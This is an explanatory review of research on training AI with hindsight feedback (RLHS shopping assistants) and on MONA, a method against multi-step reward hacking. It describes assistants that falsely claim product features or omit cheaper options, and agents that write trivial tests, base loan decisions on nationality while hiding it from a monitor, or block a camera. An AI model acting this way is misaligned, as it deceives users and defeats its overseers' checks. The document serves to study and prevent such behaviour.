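Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. In each conversation, a simulated customer wanted one of ten kinds of product, had one essential requirement, and chose among three options. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each option, though some features were marked as not specified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback.

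The larger model gave feedback by comparing two conversations and choosing the better one. With immediate feedback, it chose before the outcome was known. With partial hindsight, it was first told whether the purchased product met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it was given all the information about the outcome. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 preferences, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained assistants on 1,200 further examples.

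A utility score from −1 to 1 measured how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. Suppose a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the two models that have them cost 800 and 950 dollars. Buying the first scores 1, and buying the second scores 0.84. Buying a 600-dollar model without adjustable racks scores −1.

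As training with immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose while utility fell. With hindsight, both rose. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also scaled from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
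| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

(DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

The assistant trained with PPO on immediate feedback got an average rating of about 4.9 on the usual scale of one to five. Since −1 is the lowest possible utility, at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that failed their one requirement. It had learned to claim features that the products lacked. For example, when a customer asked for an 8K television and none of the options had that resolution, one assistant trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

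The hindsight results are much better but not yet good, because the assistant's score of 0.18 is only slightly above the 0 that customers would have scored by never buying anything. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3-8B in two other settings, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses.

An assistant trained with partial hindsight can also mislead customers by leaving out information. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. Hindsight about that purchase confirms that the racks are adjustable, so the feedback doesn't penalize the assistant for omitting the cheaper model.

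### Real customers and other tests

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use DPO-trained Llama-3-8B assistants in ten of the shopping scenarios. Half the participants used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. They rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant a second time, and buyers could return the product.

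| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the argument about foresight. People rated the two assistants almost equally until they knew the outcome, so a model could not have learned from their immediate ratings to prefer the honest one. However, immediate ratings did correlate with real utility among users of the assistant trained with hindsight, while the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant.

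They also gave the shopping models general tests of truthfulness and privacy, with no further training:

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B | After immediate feedback | After hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, change in answers to suit the user (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
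| HaluEval, spotting false answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, spotting false summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

In every row, hindsight training did best, and training on immediate feedback did worse than no training. Remarkably, what the models learned from selling televisions and dishwashers carried over to handling private data. But several of the gains over the original model are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the test results were published without margins of error.

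### How much depends on the simulator

One language model acted as customer, simulator and judge in the main experiment, so its biases could have affected the results. To check this, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched those of the participants 95% of the time. This is reassuring, although ten scenarios are a small sample. If the true rate of agreement were only 80%, all ten would still match about 11% of the time. The study with 200 people is better evidence, because they made their own decisions. However, they didn't pay for the products or have to use them, and the whole task took about five minutes.

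The outcome was also easy to simulate. Whether a dishwasher has adjustable racks depends on one line in its description, and even the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model was a useful simulator. But the consequences of advice about a career or a medical treatment depend on many later events, and nobody has a complete description to check them against. Liang and colleagues expect better world models to make the method more reliable, but acknowledge that one simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect. They tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a more capable assistant would probably be better at finding a simulator's mistakes.

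Another approach keeps the human rating but corrects how the learner interprets it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. Viewers sometimes approved because they thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of it. If the learner has a model of what the viewers believed, it can credit their approval to holding the ball rather than to what the hand did.

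In their model, a person's rating of an observation $o$ is

$$G(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega),$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the person believes that feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much they value it. The learner uses the ratings and beliefs to work out the values, then applies those values to the features that were really there. This fails if the beliefs do not vary enough. If customers assume that every 8K television is also durable to the same degree, their ratings cannot show which of the two qualities they value. The work is purely theoretical, and the learner would need a good model of what people believe, which may be as hard to build as a good simulator. Lang and Forré suggest that large language models could help to construct one.

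Developers can also wait for the real consequences. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies waste their most valuable data, because deployed models don't learn from how organizations use them or from the mistakes they make. He estimates that 30–50% of a company's computing goes to serving users. Real outcomes would avoid the simulator's errors, but it can be hard to tell what caused them. If customers who follow an assistant's advice do well, they may have been the more careful customers anyway. A company can address this by varying the advice at random, as platforms do in their experiments, but this is much less acceptable for medical treatments than for podcasts. A reward based on later satisfaction, real or simulated, also still favours any behaviour that produces that satisfaction, so some researchers would rather not train on consequences at all.

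## 2025 onward: rewarding foreseen usefulness instead of later outcomes

An agent rewarded for the later results of its actions can gain by interfering with whatever measures those results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method that removes this incentive. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task, and the agent trains on that judgement together with any immediate reward. Later events in the episode do not change the action's score.

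### Hacks that take several steps

Suppose a person looks into the kitchen at the end of the evening and scores how clean the floor looks. A cleaning robot could unscrew the light bulb early on and then skip the mopping, because dirt doesn't show in the dark. The plan needs both steps, since an unmopped floor scores badly in good light and removing the bulb gains the robot little if it mops anyway.

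In multi-step reward hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues define it, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward directly, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion and gets a good rating.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails if nobody notices, which is more likely when a hack has several steps. Early actions can spoil the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that no person has seen before. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that the overseer cannot detect.

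### The two objectives

An ordinary agent chooses the action with the best total of present and expected future rewards. A MONA agent considers only the scores for the present action:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:}\quad & a_t = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\, r(s_k,a_k)\Big]\Big)\\
\text{MONA:}\quad & a_t = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \big)
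\end{aligned}$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Without $r^A$, the second line would be ordinary training with a discount factor of zero.

Suppose the overseer gives the robot 0.5 for fetching the mop and 0.2 for unscrewing the bulb. A mopped floor later scores 0.9, less 0.3 for battery use, and a dark floor scores 1:

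| First action | Overseer's score | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the mop | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Unscrew the bulb | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Without discounting, ordinary training favours unscrewing the bulb, even though the overseer scored that step lower. MONA compares the overseer's scores, 0.5 for the mop and 0.2 for the bulb, and favours the mop. This works even if the overseer does not figure out the trick, as long as removing a bulb does not look like a useful way to start cleaning.

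In a post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of an agent's foresight. In ordinary training, most of it comes from optimization, which passes later rewards back to earlier actions. Under MONA, it comes from the reward, because the overseer thought ahead when scoring the action. Like MONA, potential-based shaping adds a score for promising steps, but it keeps the later rewards and so preserves any hack that they reinforce.

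Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best possible policy. If the approval instead equals the expected value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because in every state it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. In both results, success means high reward from the environment. If that reward has a loophole, the best policy exploits it, and approval computed from that policy's values would reward the exploit. A safe overseer therefore has to judge how useful an action is for the intended task, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will judge this correctly.

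### Earlier uses of approval

In 2009, Knox and Stone's TAMER agents relied on a trainer's approval alone, though the purpose was to learn quickly. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as a safer design. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest after careful thought, instead of the one that best achieves some goal. Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training objective and tested it.

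Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 to address agents that tamper with the approval signal. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. If the action it carries out breaks the rating system so that every rating reads 1, the false rating goes to whichever action the agent asked about. Over many trials, tampering raises the average ratings of all the lower-rated actions without changing their order, so training does not come to favour tampering. MONA also aims to steer an agent by something other than its own future reward, but Farquhar and colleagues consider the assumptions behind decoupled approval stronger than MONA's.

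### The theorem on control incentives

The formal argument for MONA uses causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each action, state and reward and an arrow from each node to those it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on a node if a path of arrows runs from its action through that node to a reward in its objective. Roughly, this means the agent could do better if it could set that node directly.

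Under ordinary training, every reward until the end of the episode counts, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof follows the arrows in the causal diagram. For example, whether the kitchen is dark at the end of the evening cannot affect the score that the robot got hours earlier for unscrewing the bulb.

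The agent is still rewarded for the overseer's approval, so it has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action, whether or not the action deserves it.

The theorem also covers only incentives, so an agent might still carry out a long hack because every step happens to look good. In the example of the mess under the rug, lifting the rug looks useful because there may be dirt beneath it, sweeping towards it looks like ordinary sweeping, and laying it flat again looks tidy. An overseer who approves each of these steps trains the robot to hide the mess. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect such accidents to be much rarer than hacks that training searches for.

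### Writing tests, judging loans and blocking a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they built to make multi-step hacks possible and easy to measure. In each comparison, both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a fixed copy of the model scored from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program. Its score for this step was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test-writing score counted a tenth as much as the programming score.

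One of the 1,149 problems asks whether a triangle has two equal sides. An agent could write ten correct tests whose answer is always "true", and then a one-line program that always returns "true". That program would pass every test and, because it is short, avoid most of the length penalty, which subtracts between 0.2 and 1 for a typical answer.

Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training reached a higher reward than MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests that the agent had not written. Its agents had learned to write correct but trivial tests. MONA's agents wrote better programs, although they also tried trivial tests during training. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests but did not reward varied ones, because the test-writing score ignored coverage. The variety therefore probably came from habits the model already had.

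Gemini was already good at such problems. To leave room for training to improve it, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. This made the experiment less natural, and they believe it subtly affected what the model explored.

The second environment used the same model to decide on invented loan applications. The agent summarized each application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. It was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a fixed monitor model deducted up to 1 point for discussing nationality in the summary. A decision earned 1 point if it matched the recorded answer and −1 if it did not.

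The researchers built the records so that the answer agreed with the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and with nationality in all of them. An agent that uses only cash flow can therefore average $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ per decision, while one that uses nationality can average 1. In five training runs per method, agents trained the ordinary way scored well above 0.4, and agents trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The monitor deducted less than 0.002 on average in both cases.

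To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' performance dropped sharply, which showed that their decisions had come to depend on the forbidden attribute, while the performance of MONA's agents did not change. The researchers also ran a check with a separate, fixed decision-maker and found that the ordinary agents first learned a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later a more profitable one that needed both steps.

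In both tasks, the ordinary agents learned the hack even though they also received a score for their first step, as in the process supervision that Lightman and colleagues used for mathematics. Scoring each step does not protect against multi-step hacks if training also passes back a later reward that outweighs the step's score.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. It should push in one box, and the camera then detects the box and ends the episode. But the agent can first block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, their returns are 0.92 and 1.80.

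The researchers calculated approval as the value of each action to a policy that does the task as intended. The agent computed its own policy from a table, without a neural network. It pushed in one box with MONA, but blocked the camera when the optimization horizon was long enough.

They also trained neural networks with PPO on this task. Two of three ordinary runs learned to block the camera, while MONA learned the intended behaviour. In another test, they started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the trick about as fast as it had learned the task from scratch. A method could look safe merely because it never discovers a hack, but this agent began with one, and changing the incentives was enough to remove it.

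### Longer horizons and worse approval

A developer can choose a horizon between MONA's single step and a whole episode by counting the real rewards for a fixed number of steps and using approval for the rest. For example, if the agent counts rewards only for the next 10 steps and the second box would fall into the hole in 20, the reward for that box doesn't reinforce blocking the camera now.

In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made hacking more common. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, presumably because it relied more on the real reward. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. This supports the intended design, in which the short horizon prevents hacking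 while approval helps the agent do the task well.

A safe horizon depends on how long the shortest hack takes. In a version of the experiment with translucent boxes, the researchers set the number of boxes needed to block the camera at one, two or three. The more boxes were needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned to block the camera. Outside such experiments, nobody knows the length of the shortest hack in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess.

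Risk also does not change in a strictly regular way as the horizon grows. In one example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent with a short horizon may also complete the first half of a long hack by chance, which can bring the second half within its horizon. With any horizon longer than one step, later rewards also influence what the agent will do next, which affects the value of its present action. The clean separation in the theorem applies only to the one-step version.

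### When approval uses the outcome

Basing approval on what an action leads to is an obvious way to improve it, but in the loan task this soon made decisions depend on nationality again. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with a rollout, in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the summary's approval. Optimization was still myopic, and the agent could not coordinate with its future self. But it could influence the frozen model, and a summary received a higher reward if it led that model to the recorded answer.

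*Math-Shepherd*'s automatic step labels, which score a step by how often a model completes the solution correctly from there, have the same structure, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval of this kind. They rank the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval for an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help | The agent can only learn plans that the overseer could carry out |
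| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge it |
| The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
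| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and the main experiments with language models used it. Outcomes can easily influence approval again without anyone noticing, for example through a prediction market, which the post lists as an acceptable source of approval. In the loan task, traders might correctly predict that a certain summary will earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning that the reward depends on nationality.

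### A reversed reward and a small reproduction

In an April 2025 revision, the researchers reported that they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score in one run of the loan task, so the agent earned reward for discussing nationality in its summaries. With ordinary training, the agent still didn't discuss nationality, and its decisions still came to depend on it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

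The penalty was therefore not what kept nationality out of the summaries, so the experiment is weaker evidence that monitoring teaches an agent to evade the monitor. The comparison between MONA and ordinary training is unaffected, but the result suggests that approval contributed little here. MONA's agents were protected because the later reward was not used to train the first step.

The original paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which is peer-reviewed. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Heath checked the camera results and tried a more realistic source of approval. He reran the table-based experiment but took the neural-network figures from the original researchers' published data, so those figures are not an independent replication.

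In place of an exact calculation of each action's value, Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded behaviour. One predicted whether an action belonged to an intended solution and the other whether it belonged to a hack, and the difference between their predictions served as approval:

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
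| Episodes with intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval did neither in 88.1% of episodes, and an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat. Heath makes the same point and notes that most of the new results come from single training runs. Language-model agents also wrote part of the code and ran some of the experiments. The training was too short to show whether learned approval would eventually produce a useful agent or lead to hacking again. The study does show that the good result in the original experiment depended heavily on an approval signal that nobody would have in practice.

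### What the method gives up

Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, in an interview whether this kind of training can produce AI that is smarter than people. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move through MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it.

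MONA gives up moves that nobody understands, whether they are brilliant or exploit a flaw in the reward. In Go, giving them up would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, people may be unable to tell the two kinds apart. The agent can still use plans that people would not have thought of, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and the agent can explain why an unfamiliar plan should work. It can also work faster and on a larger scale than any person.

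In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring would be enough. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare disguised failures and did not trust their monitors to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

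### Hacks within a single step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This would have increased their reward if the researchers had not penalized length, because such code is long.

The case for MONA therefore depends on two assumptions that Farquhar and colleagues state: single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans, and single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones. Developers can make these assumptions more likely to hold by keeping steps small enough to judge and too limited to do much damage. But smaller steps require more judgements, and they divide a plan into pieces that may each look harmless. Farquhar and colleagues are unsure how short a step would have to be to be safe for a very capable agent, and a single message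 can be enough to give away a password.

### Overseers who misjudge

A commenter on the post objected that an agent would learn to produce actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. Another commenter replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu", the overseer can see the mistake afterwards and approve going back. On this view, the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

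This argument is convincing for honest mistakes that soon become visible, but less so when the overseer is wrong in the same way every time. The reply also suggests showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many simple errors. This slightly relaxes the ban on using outcomes, but an agent is less able to manipulate the next screen than the result of a whole project.

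Another commenter suggests having AI models debate the merits of each step in front of a person, who should lower the score of any step they cannot follow, even if it is correct. The commenter argues that people are easier to fool about the result of a weeks-long task than about one of its steps. This seems right in general, but in the rug example each step looks harmless, while anyone who lifted the rug would discover the trick.

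### Ngo's doubt about myopic training

The researcher Richard Ngo raised another doubt in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), where he questioned whether short-sighted training makes an agent safer. As Farquhar and colleagues summarize it, a model may learn to plan and optimize while it works, even if its training rewarded only one step at a time. Language models, for example, write coherent paragraphs after being trained to predict one token at a time.

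An agent like this could have goals that differ from its reward. It might then use its current step to commit its future selves to a long plan, even though training gave it no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues call the concern reasonable but do not think such behavior is inevitable.

The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, but Ngo's worry is about what a model might do regardless, and the experiments can't settle that. The language-model tasks were only two steps long, and the camera agent computed its policy from a table. The test that started from a hacking policy is relevant because it shows that MONA can remove a habit of hacking. But MONA could do so only because the agent displayed the habit during training, where each step of it scored badly.

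### Foresight and hindsight feedback

MONA uses foresight feedback, a judgement made before the consequences of an action are known. The shopping experiments with RLHS seemed to show that this is the wrong time to judge, because customers rated a deceptive assistant highly until they learned what they had bought. In the loan task, judging by the outcome is what brought the hacking back. The experiments differ in which score was wrong:

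| Task | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback based on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping (RLHS) | Rewards false claims that the customer believes | Penalizes false claims that lead to a bad purchase |
| Writing tests (MONA) | Gives no extra reward for trivial tests | Rewards trivial tests that the program easily passes |
| Judging loans (MONA) | Gives no reward for using nationality | Rewards decisions that use nationality |

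In the shopping task, what the customer found out afterwards was true, and the assistant could not change it. The customer's immediate judgement was therefore the less reliable feedback. Farquhar and colleagues class this kind of flattery and deception as single-step hacking, which they do not claim MONA prevents. If the customer's opinion right after the chat served as the approval, MONA would also reward the lie.

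In the loan task, the overseer's judgement was narrow but harmless. The outcome score was wrong by design, because it rewarded agreement with records that correlated with nationality. In the programming task, the agent wrote the tests that later measured its success, so an honest report of that outcome would have shown the overseer only that the hack had worked.

The results do not conflict, because each experiment shows that training exploits whichever score is unreliable. Foresight would have worked in the shop if the overseer had had the full list of product features and known at once that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. If the outcome in the programming task had been the score on the separate tests that the agent didn't write, hindsight would have worked there.

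The recommendations do conflict when developers cannot tell which score is more reliable. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to use foresight feedback and to deal with single-step deception by other means, such as helping overseers check claims, because a more capable agent will find more ways to shape the outcomes by which people judge it. But it will also find better ways to persuade an overseer in advance. The rolled-out loan task comes closest to a direct comparison. Foresight feedback did better there, but the researchers had designed the task to make the outcome misleading.

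Outcomes may also be hard to keep from influencing approval for long, because human overseers will see how earlier plans turned out and learn from them. Suppose kitchens without light bulbs keep getting excellent reports, and nobody finds out why. After a year, an overseer might sincerely believe that unscrewing the bulb is a good way to start cleaning.
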